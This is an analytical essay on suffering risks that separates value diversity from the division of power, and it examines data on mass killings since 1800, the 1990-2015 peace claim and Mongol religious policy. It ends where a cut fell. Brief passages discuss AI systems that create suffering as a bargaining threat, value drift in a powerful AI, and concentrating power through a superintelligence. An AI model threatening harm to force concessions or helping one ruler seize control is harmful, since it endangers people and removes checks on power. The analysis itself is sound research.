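# Value diversity and the distribution of power in arguments about deliberately caused suffering

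## How diverse values differ from divided power

Suffering risks, or s-risks, are risks of suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has existed. The idea comes from researchers who study the long-term future and think that technology for settling space or creating huge numbers of new minds could multiply suffering. DiGiovanni's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* follows David Althaus and Lukas Gloor (2016) in defining them as "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts". "Significant" is relative to all the suffering that could be expected in the future and that intelligent life from Earth might have some control over. People killed about 70 billion land animals for meat in 2020, but even factory farming does not qualify under Tobias Baumann's *A typology of s-risks* (2018), which requires suffering several orders of magnitude above today's total.

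Political arguments about s-risks often depend on the word "pluralism". Some hold that a pluralistic world is safe from fanatics because nobody can impose a single creed on everyone else. Others hold that it leads to threats and war because its members want incompatible things and nobody can stop them from fighting. Both views can be right, since the word covers both how much people's values differ and how many independent actors hold power. These can vary separately: for example, one emperor can rule people of a dozen religions, while two states that share a doctrine can still go to war.

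### Suffering that someone intends

Baumann sorts s-risks by how they come about. In an incidental s-risk, suffering is a by-product of someone pursuing another goal, as it is when farmers look for the cheapest way to produce meat. A natural s-risk can arise without a powerful agent. For example, wild animals might suffer from hunger, disease and predators on a great many planets. In an agential s-risk, an agent causes the suffering on purpose. Arguments about fanatics and threats concern only agential s-risks.

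Baumann lists several motives for deliberately causing suffering. Some people enjoy inflicting pain. Some hate a religious, ethnic or political out-group enough to want to hurt its members as much as possible. Some believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, and penal systems past and present have acted on that belief with extraordinary cruelty. The parties to an escalating conflict may also threaten to bring about the worst outcome they can devise, to make the other side give in.

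A threat, meaning a declared intention to harm someone unless they comply, differs from the other causes of deliberate suffering. Unlike a sadist, who wants the suffering, someone who makes a threat wants a concession and would rather never carry the threat out. DiGiovanni describes how AI systems that fail to reach a compromise may create suffering as a tactic, although none of them values it for its own sake and all of them end up worse off. So a society could keep every sadist and bigot away from power and still face agential s-risks if it contained several actors who could hurt each other and could not settle their disputes. Conversely, a cruel ruler with no rivals has nobody to threaten but may still torture people.

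David Althaus and co-authors propose a "fanatical triad" of traits to describe people who want the suffering, or at least feel no qualms about it. The first is dogmatic certainty that some book, leader or party is infallible and that doubting it is evil as well as mistaken. The second is hatred of an out-group, within a view of the world as a war between good and evil. The third is a readiness to use any means. Each trait comes in degrees, and they think the most dangerous fanaticism needs high levels of all three. Their "Bayesian Nazi" hates but lacks certainty, so he might change his mind. Someone without hatred has no motive for mass harm, and a hateful person who shrinks from violence does little damage. Strong conviction alone does not make someone a fanatic in their sense. Their example is Martin Luther King Jr., who held views that were radical for his time but built coalitions across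 racial lines and opposed violence.

All three characteristics describe a person's mind, and someone can have them while commanding an army, sitting in an opposition party or holding no political power at all. Althaus and co-authors therefore distinguish fanaticism from totalitarianism, which is a political system, and note that fanatics can exist under any system.

### What "pluralism" can mean

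Value diversity is the degree to which people differ in what they ultimately want. Much visible disagreement is about facts instead. *Convergence and Compromise*, from the research organisation Forethought, notes that people with very different worldviews agree on the value of health, wealth and autonomy, and that much apparent moral disagreement comes from disagreement about how the world works. Forethought does not take this as good evidence that everyone's morals will converge, which seems right, since people who agree on health and wealth can still disagree about much else. Because parties and churches can differ over facts as well as ultimate values, counting them is a poor measure of value diversity.

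It also matters whether values differ among *subjects*, the people who live under an order, or among *powerholders*, the people or groups with a real share in deciding what happens. In a draft paper summarised in *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026), Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen argue for diversity among the members of a society. They argue that people who care intensely about different things will between them cure cancer, help the homeless and protest against unjust governments, and that a few of those who explore odd moral visions may make a real advance. The argument applies even to people with no political power, provided that someone lets them pursue what they care about. It also includes an exception for Nazis, so even supporters of moral diversity want a limit on it, and someone has to enforce that limit.

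Diversity among powerholders is separate from diversity among their subjects, since a dictator can govern people with very different values and still hear only one opinion. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* explains why diversity among subjects cannot simply replace diversity among powerholders. Someone without power can argue for a rare value system but may lack the resources to develop it. They may also argue less forcefully because they depend on the goodwill of the powerful, or the powerful may ignore them.

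*Toleration* means the rules or habits that let people with different values live side by side. French history shows that it can change greatly while diversity remains. Henry IV granted Protestants limited rights of worship with the Edict of Nantes in 1598, and his grandson Louis XIV revoked the edict in 1685. In both years, France had Catholics and Protestants and was ruled by one king, but the policy had changed.

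Philosophers use "value pluralism" in a different sense. In the best-known version, the 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, the Oxford historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin argued that there are many genuine human goods, among them liberty, equality, justice and mercy, that they sometimes clash, and that no master value exists to which they can all be reduced to settle the conflict. This is a claim about values themselves, so its truth doesn't depend on how many people hold which opinions. If everyone came to agree with Berlin, the world would be a little less diverse, but value pluralism would be no more or less true.

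Berlin thought value pluralism bore on politics. He blamed a great deal of slaughter on the belief that all good things must fit together in one final arrangement, since any number of victims can seem justified if their deaths help bring it about. Someone who really accepts value pluralism will struggle to share the fanatic's certainty that one goal overrides all others. But the theory gives only weak protection, because a ruler can agree that liberty and order are both genuine goods, with no ranking between them, and still choose order every time. Berlin told the interviewer Ramin Jahanbegloo that he believed in both liberalism and pluralism and saw no logical connection between them.

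### What "distributed power" can mean

A world is usually called "multipolar" when power is divided among several sovereigns, none of which can dictate to the others. Power can also be divided within one state, among *internal checks* such as courts, legislatures, voters and federal units. Either arrangement can exist without the other. Two hundred absolute monarchies would form a multipolar world with no internal checks, while a democratic world republic would have internal checks but be the only sovereign.

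The two arrangements also restrain a bad government in different ways. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists what can happen to a bad state that has neighbours. Competitors may overtake it, and other states may invade or intervene. Some of its people may emigrate, foreign technology may filter in, and the sight of better-run societies may inspire reform or revolution. None of these can restrain a bad government if there are no other states outside it. Even where there are, most of these processes are slow, and the quick one is war. An independent court or a lost election can stop a ruler earlier and with less harm, if the ruler has not yet taken over the courts or abolished elections.

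Bostrom's "singleton", here called a single controller, is a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. It can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. In an online message written while he was still looking for a good definition, Bostrom (1998) said that a singleton does not imply a unity of mind and could contain many independent minds. The later paper compares it to a liberal democratic state, whose inhabitants pursue many different goals and may elect the people who set the state's goals.

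Bostrom's definition also includes a world in which all advanced cultures come to accept fundamentally the same values, even with no common government. The "agency" is then the shared values together with everyone who holds them. This is harmless for most purposes, but it treats agreement in values as unity of command, and the two need to be kept separate here. It is cleaner to count controllers by who can act without anyone else's permission, so that ten independent states with one creed count as ten controllers.

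The distinction matters because people can hold the same values and want incompatible things. In the *Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant retells a pledge attributed to Francis I of France to want whatever his rival, the emperor Charles V, wanted. Both wanted Milan. Two rulers who each put their own country's glory first agree about what matters in life, but that agreement does nothing to keep the peace between them.

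With controllers on one side and values on the other, there are four combinations.

| | Shared values | Diverse values |
|---|---|---|
| **One controller** | A world government over people who have all come to accept one moral code | Bostrom's world republic, full of people with disparate goals; on a smaller scale, the early Mongol Empire, which tolerated several religions |
| **Several controllers** | Communist Vietnam and communist Cambodia, at war in 1978 and 1979; the democracies of Western Europe today, at peace | The United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War |

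In the top row, "values" means the values of the people under the controller. In the bottom row, it means the values that the separate powers profess, though people within each power may share values or differ. The table omits internal checks, which would need a third dimension. It still shows that "pluralism" could refer to the top right cell, to either of the bottom cells, or only to the bottom right. The cell with several controllers and shared values contains both a war and a lasting peace, so neither the number of powers nor their agreement on doctrine can fully explain conflict.

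### Where the two get joined

Hardly anyone would deny the distinction when asked. It tends to disappear in the middle of an argument about something else.

A commenter in an online discussion of multipolar futures lists three worries about a world with a single controller: humanity would have all its eggs in one basket, cultural evolution needs a population of "cultures / polities", and the commenter has "vague instincts" that diversity is less fragile than "homogeneity or centralisation". The first is a good worry about power, because if the only government goes bad, no other government is left to help. The other two treat a culture as if it were a polity and homogeneity as if it were centralisation. But one polity can contain many cultures, and Bostrom suggests that a good single controller might deliberately maintain different societies and regional diversity within that polity.

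The commenter could reply that a controller who deliberately maintains diversity can also end it, as Louis XIV did when he withdrew toleration from French Protestants in 1685. This is a serious objection to a single controller, but it concerns who can withdraw toleration, and it would apply just as much to a small country with a strong king.

In an article about how many people should share control over the long-term future, Forethought makes the more careful inference that concentrated power likely means fewer value systems among those in control. This reasoning is sound if rulers are drawn at random. If one person in a hundred holds some moral view, ten random rulers will include at least one such person a little under 10 percent of the time, and a thousand almost certainly will. But rulers are not drawn at random. Forethought's model counts powerholders and assumes that they differ from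 one another about as much as two randomly selected living people do, which Forethought acknowledges is a major limitation. A small group that seizes power is more likely to be a close-knit set of colleagues with similar backgrounds. Ten officials who rose through the same party because they think alike may bring no more diversity of values than one of them would.

The inference has a second gap, which matters more for threats. A million voters in one republic and a million independent warlords are both a million powerholders, but the voters can outvote a sadist, while the warlords have to fight him or pay him. Forethought does say that the value of diversity depends heavily on the governance regime, a caveat that is central for anyone worried about threats. For instance, it depends on whether large numbers of actors can coordinate and whether one actor alone can destroy a great deal.

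The most influential place where the ideas meet is probably a list of risk factors that Baumann drew up, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risk factors for s-risks*. (The centre is a research group that works on reducing such risks.) A risk factor here is something that makes s-risks more likely or more severe, without being an s-risk itself. There are four:

- advanced technological capabilities, above all the ability to settle space;
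- a lack of efforts to prevent s-risks, whether from ignorance, competitive pressure or indifference;
- inadequate security and law enforcement;
- polarisation and divergence of values.

Baumann guesses that a world with all four failings would be more than four times as bad as a world with only one, because a society that works well in other respects can partly make up for it.

The entry on law enforcement is about power. Civilisation contains many actors, some of whom want to harm others. The worst case is a complete breakdown of the rule of law, but even a working state may fail to stop rogue actors in time if its surveillance and interception are unreliable, and nobody knows how to police powerful autonomous AI systems. Baumann also suspects that, for s-risks, strong defence may be worse than strong attack, although people usually worry more about weapons that favour attack. If no power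 can invade another, its neighbours cannot deter it from harming the people inside its own borders.

According to a footnote to that entry, this risk factor "may not be relevant" if a single controller emerges. That is true of criminals and warlords beneath the controller, but not of the controller itself. If the only government on Earth is the bad actor, the security problem is as bad as it can be, because the police work for that government.

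The entry on values in the Center on Long-Term Risk list combines divergence with polarisation in its title, although the text briefly distinguishes them. It says that divergence is a risk especially when people have no understanding for other perspectives, and that people with different value systems may still tolerate each other, for example because they are unsure of their own morals. The entry then gives four reasons why divergence is dangerous. Powerful factions might disregard everyone else's concerns. Compromise would be hard, so easy measures against suffering would go unused. Conflicts between factions might escalate to worst-case outcomes. A wider spread of values also makes it more likely that someone's values are very bad, including hatred, sadism and a wish for revenge.

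One way to check how many of these reasons are really about values is to imagine the same factions under an authority that reliably enforces a ban on deliberate harm. Escalation mostly goes away, because it requires factions that can attack each other with nobody to stop them. The danger from the sadist shrinks a lot, since he cannot act on his desires. Compromise stays difficult, though a legislature may help. The risk that a strong faction abuses a weak one depends on whether the strong faction controls the authority, which is a question about internal checks. Only the last of the four reasons, the one about the spread of values, follows from value diversity by itself, and even that spread only raises the odds that a sadist exists, who would still need the means to hurt people.

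According to the list's discussion of how the factors interact, enforcing some basic rules, such as a ban on direct and deliberate harm and on threats of it, would plausibly help prevent the worst outcomes "even in worlds with polarised values". So where enforcement works, divergent values seem compatible with avoiding agential s-risks. This judgement comes from a short, openly speculative essay, and no one has tested it, but it counts against the habit of citing the list as evidence that value diversity is dangerous in itself.

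Better values may also help less than one would hope. According to another footnote in the list, more compassion could even increase agential s-risks. The footnote does not explain why, but presumably the reason is that a threat to torture strangers only works on someone who cares about strangers.

DiGiovanni recommends reducing polarisation, partly because, with more compromise, the votes of even a small minority who care about weaker beings could prevent much suffering. DiGiovanni claims this only for incidental and natural s-risks. Two other mechanisms are relevant to deliberate cruelty, and neither requires people to want the same things. More stable democracies make it harder for malevolent people to take power, which is a benefit of internal checks. More cooperation between states slows the technological races that contribute to conflict.

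### Two questions for any case

When someone cites a historical episode or an imagined future as evidence about "pluralism", two questions help clarify what it is evidence for.

It helps to identify what, if anything, checked the cruel actor: a foreign army, a court, an election, a disobedient official, the actor's own scruples or a simple lack of means. "Pluralism" might describe several of these, but a case in which a foreign army stopped the actor is not evidence for or against the merits of a diverse population. If nothing stopped the actor, it is useful to find out which of these checks were missing and which were present but failed.

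Threats and conflicts sometimes arise because the parties have ultimate aims that cannot both be achieved. Other times, the parties want the same city, or would accept a deal but neither trusts the other to keep it. To distinguish the effects of diverse values from those of divided power, we can ask whether the parties would still have fought if they had held the same values, and whether they would have stopped if they had been under a common authority but kept their own values.

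## Mass killings since 1800 by regime and by motive

A long list of atrocities is a better place to start than a single one, which can be picked to suit a theory. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (Althaus et al.), the essay that introduced the fanatical triad, counts 116 events since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people and together killed 266 million. It sorts the deaths by the type of regime responsible and by whether fanaticism drove the killing. Regime type roughly indicates how strong the internal checks on power were, and motive reflects the killers' values.

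### What counts, and how they sort it

Althaus and co-authors count only intentional mass killings, not epidemics or accidental famines, because they want to know what people with power choose to do. The line between intentional and accidental deaths is hard to draw. They include the Holodomor, the famine in Soviet Ukraine in 1932 and 1933, on the grounds that Stalin deliberately made it worse. They leave out the famine of Mao's Great Leap Forward (around 30 million deaths) and the famines in British India (25 to 30 million), which they blame on terrible policy rather than a wish to kill. The Atlantic and Arab slave trades each killed more than 15 million people, but they are also left out because most of those deaths came before 1800.

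The rule is also looser for some events. Twentieth-century records are good enough to separate violent deaths from other deaths. The totals for the Taiping Rebellion and the Dungan Revolt in China, and for King Leopold II's rule over the Congo, include deaths from disease and hunger. Direct violence probably caused about half the deaths in the two Chinese wars.

The essay divides perpetrators into totalitarian regimes, authoritarian regimes, democracies and non-governmental groups. An authoritarian regime concentrates power in one leader or party but leaves people some private life. A totalitarian regime also imposes complete ideological control and mass mobilisation, and destroys almost all private life. The main fanatical ideologies are totalitarian communism, fascist ethno-nationalism and religious fundamentalism. Althaus and co-authors thought fanaticism was among the handful of most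 important causes in eight of the ten worst events. The exceptions are Leopold's Congo, where the main motive was greed, and the First World War, which they put down to competition between great powers.

The breakdown by regime and motive covers only events with more than 500,000 deaths, which account for 253 million of the 266 million deaths. The percentages are shares of the 253 million. Totalitarian regimes caused 153 million deaths (60 percent), authoritarian regimes 76 million (30 percent) and democracies less than 3 percent. Fanatical actors caused 174 million deaths (69 percent) across all types of regime, including 138 million of the 153 million under totalitarian regimes.

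| Deaths in millions | Fanatical | Not classed as fanatical | All motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Totalitarian regimes** | 138 | 15 | 153 |
| **Everyone else** | 36 | 64 | 100 |
| **Total** | 174 | 79 | 253 |

Althaus and co-authors call only 40 million of the 79 million deaths non-fanatical. The other 39 million presumably occurred in events with mixed or unclear motives.

Fanatics caused about nine in ten of the deaths under totalitarian regimes and a little over a third of the other deaths. Regime and motive therefore mostly cover the same events, and only the smaller cells can help to separate them. Fanatics killed 36 million people outside totalitarian states, which is a reason not to worry about totalitarianism alone. The other 64 million deaths outside those states, a quarter of all the deaths, were coded as not involving fanatics either, so there is also reason to worry about more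 than fanaticism and totalitarianism.

### How sturdy the numbers are

The ten worst events account for 181 million deaths, or 68 percent of the 266 million, so the result depends mostly on a few decisions about how to treat large events. For example, the Second World War is listed as three entries but could have been listed as one. Ranking events by deaths as a share of world population would probably bring the Napoleonic Wars into the top ten and reduce the number of fanatical events there from eight to seven.

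One critic objected that selecting intentional killings and then finding fanaticism behind them is circular. Althaus replied that people also kill on purpose for resources, strategy or personal glory, so the result could have been different. He is right, but the selection does affect the size of the fanatical share. Adding the Great Leap Forward (30 million deaths) and the Indian famines (27.5 million) would bring the total to about 310 million. Fanatics would still be responsible for most of the deaths, with a share of 66 percent if the Great Leap Forward counts as fanatical, as Althaus thinks it should, and 56 percent if it doesn't.

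The low figure for democracies is much less robust. If the Indian famines count against Britain, and Britain counts as a democracy, the democratic share rises to roughly a tenth. Nineteenth-century Britain was only partly democratic, so Althaus and co-authors could reasonably reject that coding. But however Britain is classified, Indians had no vote in the parliament that ruled them. The Congolese had no vote in Belgium either, which had an elected parliament while Leopold ran the Congo as a private possession. Internal checks protect the people who can use them, and a table with one regime per event doesn't show how many of the victims were unable to use them.

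Other researchers use different criteria for what to count. *Isolating the Roles of Religion Ethnicity and Political Ideology in Mass Atrocities* (2021) counts incidents with at least 1,000 deaths and includes famines in which a government wilfully neglected policies that could have saved millions. The paper also warns that its regressions establish correlations, not causes, which applies at least as much to a table of totals.

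The figures are shares of deaths, not rates, so they don't adjust for how common each type of regime was. Few people lived in democracies for much of the nineteenth century, so democracies had fewer opportunities to commit mass killings. Totalitarian states appeared only in the twentieth century and never ruled most of the world's people, so their 60 percent share understates how deadly they were relative to the number of people they ruled and how long they ruled them.

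### Whose motive, and which cause

Classifying mass killings by motive is harder than counting the dead. Althaus and co-authors, who say they are not historians, classified the killings themselves and remain unsure about many of their decisions. An article on Just Security, a website about law and national security, describes two lines of research that complicate such classifications. The first casts doubt on the idea that most of those who carry out the killing are zealots. It began with Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men*, a study of a German reserve police battalion that took part in the Holocaust, and scholars have since extended it to Rwanda, Cambodia and Serbia. The second concerns leaders, whose decisions were often erratic and whose violence often served practical, self-interested ends.

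The essay concedes much of this, describing some followers as conformists and others as cynical opportunists. A few fanatics at the top may be enough to make an event fanatical, even if most of the killers just went along. That seems a sensible way to classify events, as long as readers don't take "174 million deaths by fanatical actors" as a claim about every killer's state of mind.

Causes can also overlap, so their shares can add up to far more than 100 percent, and the 69 percent for fanaticism does not reduce the share for any other cause. According to the essay, power-seeking and competition were present in essentially all atrocities. Someone who tested for power-seeking as generously as for fanaticism might well find power-seeking in all ten of the worst events.

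The category of fanaticism can also be stretched. In 1965 and 1966, Indonesia's army and its allies killed between 500,000 and a million people in a purge of communists, with American encouragement and intelligence support. When a reader raised this as a crime that liberal states had abetted, Althaus agreed that the United States bore substantial responsibility, but attributed the killings largely to fanatical anti-communism, "especially on the US side". This is partly right, but it means that a democracy with courts, elections and a free press either helped fanatics or acted fanatically itself, in a country whose people could not vote it out. Listing the killings under a single regime would leave out part of what happened.

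The regime and motive columns are not independent either. They overlap partly by definition, because "complete ideological control" is one of the criteria for a totalitarian regime. A dictator who cares only about money will rarely meet it, however many people he kills. Althaus and co-authors also argue that fanatics create totalitarian states. Hitler, Lenin, Stalin and Mao all held fanatical views years before they took power. Someone who thinks that a large part of humanity is irredeemably evil can hardly accept that those people should vote or have equal rights.

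If that is right, some of the harm that seems to come from the regime really comes from its founders' values. But regimes also shape values. The essay mentions Nazi party members who may have started out only moderately anti-Semitic, and whose beliefs then shifted because extreme views helped their careers and dissent was deadly. North and South Korea differ in both ideology and regime, so comparing them can't separate the two effects, although the essay describes them as almost a natural experiment on fanaticism.

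Deaths are also an imperfect measure of deliberate suffering. North Korea's government has killed a few hundred thousand people in recent decades, but that toll doesn't reflect that it keeps most of its 26 million citizens in misery and runs camps where guards torture prisoners. The motive column lists Leopold's Congo under greed, but the cruelty there was deliberate. His men cut off workers' hands to punish them and to threaten the rest into producing more rubber.

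The list is not evidence about how many independent powers the world should have, because all 116 events happened in a world with several sovereign states and none happened under a single global controller. It also doesn't record how much values differed among the killers, their rulers or their victims. At most, it supports the view that fanatics without internal checks are especially deadly.

### An argument about imbalance of power

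A commenter on the essay instead blames most such killings on the imbalance of power. The commenter argues that European colonisers in the Americas, Australia and Africa were far better armed than the people they attacked, and would have fought and won for material gain even without an ideology. The Mongols, in the commenter's view, had simply found a very effective way to wage war. The commenter compares ideology to a little man riding an elephant that would trample just as many people without him. Stalin's Great Purge is an exception, because it was useless and self-destructive and seems to be the fault of ideology. The commenter wants people to be able to fight back against anyone bigger who threatens them.

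The count of atrocities can't refute this because it starts in 1800. It leaves out the Mongol conquests, the conquest of the Americas and most of the slave trade, which are among the best examples of mass killing for land and profit.

One of the essay's authors replied that the commenter had the effect of imbalance backwards. Costly wars are more likely when several actors have similar power, because when one is overwhelmingly stronger, the others submit or lose quickly. The author argued that the values of whoever holds power matter most, since a dominant power with liberal democratic norms brings peace, while one with a fanatical ideology brings genocide. The author's main example was the period from about 1990 to 2015, when the United States had the greatest power advantage in modern history. The author considers those years among the most peaceful in terms of both wars between states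 and mass atrocities.

The commenter and the author may both be right, because the commenter was thinking about the imbalance between colonisers and the people they conquered, and the author about imbalance between rival great powers. Overwhelming superiority could reduce the number of wars, which need two sides able to fight, while making it easier to massacre people who cannot fight back.

The commenter's examples don't answer the author's other point about suffering, that a conqueror who just wants an empire has no reason to torture anyone forever and might be open to compromise. This is a good reason to fear fanatics more than such conquerors when the worry is extreme suffering rather than the number of dead. But a conqueror without any hatred may still use atrocities to make the next city surrender.

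### The years from 1990 to 2015

The claim holds up fairly well for wars between states. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish research project that records deaths in organised violence, lists only a small number of such wars in those years. None killed nearly as many people in battle as the Cold War-era wars in Korea, in Vietnam, or between Iran and Iraq. But American dominance can't explain how peace between the strongest powers began, because the United States and the Soviet Union had already avoided fighting each other directly for more than forty years, when neither dominated the other.

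The claim about mass atrocities is much weaker. In Rwanda in 1994, Hutu extremists in the government, the army and the militias killed between 500,000 and 800,000 people, most of them Tutsi, in about a hundred days. The genocide makes 1994 the deadliest year in the Uppsala figures, which begin in 1989. The United States, which had the world's strongest army and the liberal norms that the author praises, voted with the rest of the UN Security Council to withdraw most of the peacekeepers. The dominant power's good values were not enough to stop the killing, because its leaders did not care enough about Rwanda to act.

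The Rwandan Patriotic Front, a mostly Tutsi rebel army, ended the genocide by defeating the government in July. This supports the commenter, who wants potential victims to have the means to resist, but the aftermath supports the author. Many of the killers fled to what was then Zaire and regrouped in refugee camps near the border. Rwanda's new government sent troops after them in 1996 and helped overthrow Zaire's president in the First Congo War.

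The Second Congo War, from 1998 to 2003, closely resembled the author's picture of several armed powers with no authority above them. Rwanda and Uganda backed rebels against the Congolese government, while Angola, Zimbabwe and Namibia sent soldiers to defend it. Rwanda and Uganda then fought each other over the Congolese city of Kisangani, although they had been allies and had no great difference in creed. Both wanted control of the city, and no authority could make them share it.

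The International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, estimated that the conflict and its aftermath had caused 5.4 million deaths by 2007, mostly through disease and hunger. Other researchers think the true number is much lower. Even so, the wars are strong evidence against calling the period peaceful. Althaus and co-authors count deaths from disease and starvation in Leopold's Congo, and the same rule would put the later Congo wars among the larger events on their list. The Uppsala project mostly classifies the fighting as civil war with foreign involvement, so it hardly appears in a graph of wars between states.

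The author acknowledged the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, but said that their casualties were orders of magnitude below those of the great conflicts of the twentieth century. The comparison is fair for the world wars. The author partly explained the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan as responses to the fanatics behind the attacks of September 11, 2001. This explanation fits Afghanistan much better than Iraq, whose government had no part in the attacks. Iraq is also a poor example of violence ending when a weaker side loses quickly, because the American invasion defeated Saddam Hussein's army in weeks but years of insurgency and sectarian killing followed.

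Even a calm quarter of a century would prove little, because a few enormous events account for so much of the killing. The essay's ten worst events fall within about 225 years. If they had occurred at random, with the same chance every year, a given 25-year period would have had about a one in three chance of containing none of them, or about two in five if the three entries for the Second World War count as one. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, describes a similar pattern over a longer span of history, in which everyday life becomes safer while rare catastrophes become larger. Under that pattern, we would expect quiet decades before the next catastrophe.

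The commenter cares about whether victims can resist, and would presumably be satisfied with evenly matched states that all shared one creed. The author cares about which values the powerful hold, and would accept a world whose rulers were all the same kind of liberal. Neither is therefore arguing about value diversity. Rwanda suggests that the author's condition needs strengthening, since the dominant power must be willing to protect people as well as disinclined to kill them. Congo suggests that being able to fight back can protect people from one massacre and still lead to the next war.

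### What if good values don't last?

The commenter also made an argument that doesn't depend on history. If we build something powerful and benevolent, its values may still drift, and no mathematical result rules this out. To keep it benevolent, people would need to be able to influence it even when it didn't want them to, which the commenter says is the same as having power over it. So anyone who wants lasting benevolence has to want power to be spread out.

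The argument seems right up to the last step, where "spread out" could mean several things. Power is spread out when voters can dismiss a government, and also when its neighbours have armies. The danger from drift depends greatly on which of these we choose. Suppose any ruler has a 10 percent chance of turning cruel, and power passes from one ruler to ten people whose values drift independently. The chance that at least one of them turns cruel is 65 percent. If each has an army, cruelty has become more likely somewhere, though each cruel ruler controls fewer people and has rivals who might intervene. If the ten instead sit on a council that needs six votes to act, the chance of a cruel majority is about 1 in 7,000.

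Real councils are much less safe than that, since members who hear the same propaganda and fear the same colleagues tend to end up agreeing. Value diversity among powerholders could help, but only if a rule also stops any one of them from acting alone.

Another commenter objected that imbalances of power had also done some good, since Western conquest spread useful traditions of philosophy around the world. This commenter called the process terrible overall, but did not want to remove imbalances without something to replace their benefits. The first commenter answered that monopoly can also bring stagnation, and that competition probably works best when power is moderately unequal. This amendment is sensible, but it makes the original proposal less simple.

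*Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, a later essay on artificial superintelligence (ASI), disputes the idea that drift is mostly a danger. It argues that past rulers were made worse by competition for power, not by power itself. Kings had rivals who might kill them and advisers who lied to them. In its view, a ruler with a loyal and honest superintelligence would have nothing to fear, could be generous while giving up almost nothing, and would probably become a better person over the centuries. The essay puts the chance of a good outcome at 90 to 99 percent, but calls this a guess. It also opposes giving such systems to many people because each of them might use one to invent new weapons, which is the same danger as with the ten armies.

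No ruler has ever been that secure, so history can't test the theory directly. For anyone worried about extreme suffering, the estimate's 1 to 10 percent chance of a truly horrible ruler is very large, because nobody could ever remove that ruler. Even a decent ruler wouldn't automatically improve. In *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?*, a companion discussion, a critic points out that the ruler would first have to ask the AI for help in becoming a better person, and that most people would never think of doing so.

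## Empires with one ruler and many faiths

The Mongol and Ottoman empires both ruled people of many religions, and for most of their history one man held final authority. Religious minorities in both were often safer than they would have been in Western Europe at the time. Yet Mongol armies massacred whole cities, and in 1915 an Ottoman government set out to destroy the Armenians, who had lived under the sultans for centuries.

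### Whom the Mongols tolerated

Genghis Khan became ruler of all Mongolia in 1206 and spent the next two decades conquering much of northern China and Central Asia. The first recorded Mongol grant of religious freedom dates from 1217, when his general Jebe invaded a Central Asian kingdom whose last ruler had persecuted Muslim clerics. Jebe sent a herald to announce that everyone should keep their own religion. Atwood, in *Validation by Holiness or Sovereignty*, attributes this to politics, since the Mongols wanted the local people to accept their rule.

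Genghis and his heirs also rewarded the clergy. Under his son Ögedei, who took the throne in 1229, Buddhist, Christian, Daoist and Muslim clergy were exempt from taxes, and in return they prayed for the khan and his family. Later rulers kept renewing this arrangement. In 1314 a Mongol emperor of China confirmed it for a Daoist temple, and in 1357 a khan on the Volga confirmed it in very similar terms for the head of the Russian church.

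Atwood thinks the eighteenth-century historian Edward Gibbon was wrong to compare this policy to the ideas of John Locke. In Atwood's account, the Mongols believed that all four religions prayed to the same god, who listened to upright people of any creed and had given Genghis his victories. The clergy's job was to keep heaven's favor for the dynasty. Religions that didn't fit this picture were treated much less favorably. The Ismailis, a Muslim sect with its own fortresses in Iran, assassinated Mongol commanders and sheltered people fleeing Mongol taxes. Genghis's grandson Möngke had the fortresses destroyed in the 1250s, and the Mongols killed anyone who would not renounce the faith.

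*Chinggisid pluralism and religious competition* (Brack, 2022) explains why the Mongols cared little about doctrine and a great deal about ritual. Their religion was mainly a way to get help in this world, such as healing or victory, and they judged other people's priests by whether their prayers worked. Heresy didn't bother them, but they thought someone who refused to join in a ritual might put the khan in danger. In 1246 they executed Michael of Chernigov, a Christian prince, because he would not walk between two fires that were supposed to drive off evil spirits, or bow to an image of Genghis.

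Obedient communities could lose their protection too. In 1280 Qubilai (Kublai Khan), a grandson of Genghis Khan, took offence when Muslims refused to eat Mongol food. He decreed death for anyone who slaughtered animals in the Muslim or Jewish way or performed a circumcision, and told the Muslims that they were his slaves. The decree did not outlast his reign. In Iran, the Mongol ruler Arghun was a generous patron of Buddhists, but his son Ghazan converted to Islam in 1295 and destroyed their sanctuaries, including one that held portraits of his father. Brack points out that Buddhism in Iran had depended on the dynasty. It declined once the court turned to Islam.

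### How many people the Mongols killed

Mongol commanders usually gave a city the chance to surrender, and people who refused risked a massacre. Those who paid tribute and supplied troops could expect protection, and the Korean kingdom of Goryeo even kept its own kings after decades of resistance. According to *Mongol Genocides of the Thirteenth Century* (2023), the Mongols used massacres widely but more judiciously than one might expect, and people who accuse them of genocide often misunderstand the purpose of the killing.

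Nobody knows how many people the Mongols killed. The Persian historian Juvaini, who worked for them, put the dead at 1.3 million in the city of Merv alone, while Ibn al-Athir, who lived at the time, put them at 700,000. History Revealed's *The brutal brilliance of Genghis Khan* warns that medieval chroniclers routinely multiplied their numbers, sometimes by ten. A tenth of Juvaini's figure would still be 130,000 people. For Baghdad, which Genghis's grandson Hülegü captured in 1258, a later chronicler reported 800,000 deaths, and Hülegü himself claimed about 200,000 in a letter to the king of France. Hülegü had his own reason to exaggerate, because people surrender sooner when they are frightened.

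The most often repeated death toll, about 40 million, goes back to an atlas of population history that Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. Most of that total is for China, where the estimate depends on comparing censuses. *China under the Mongols*, a set of university course notes, gives a population of 120 million in 1200, 70 million in 1290 and 60 million in 1393. The drop might be due to killing or to a census that missed tens of millions of people.

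Some historians also blame the plague. *Was There a “Thirteenth-and-Fourteenth-Century Turning-Point”?* calls it unproven that plague devastated China as it did Europe, and cites a study of elite Chinese households that found no fall in life expectancy between 1040 and 1374, though elite families may have been better able to escape both plague and soldiers. A plague in the last decades of Mongol rule also came too late to explain a low count in 1290. The Mongols probably killed millions of people, but the figure of 40 million is largely a guess about missing tax records.

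### Did conquest need an ideology?

The commenter who blamed past atrocities on unequal power thought the Mongols just wanted an empire and didn't see their enemies as evil. But a footnote in the essay on fanaticism cites scholars who think Genghis came to believe the supreme sky god had chosen him, and that he treated anyone who denied his right to rule the world as an enemy. The commenter thought this was weak evidence compared with the religious toleration of the early empire.

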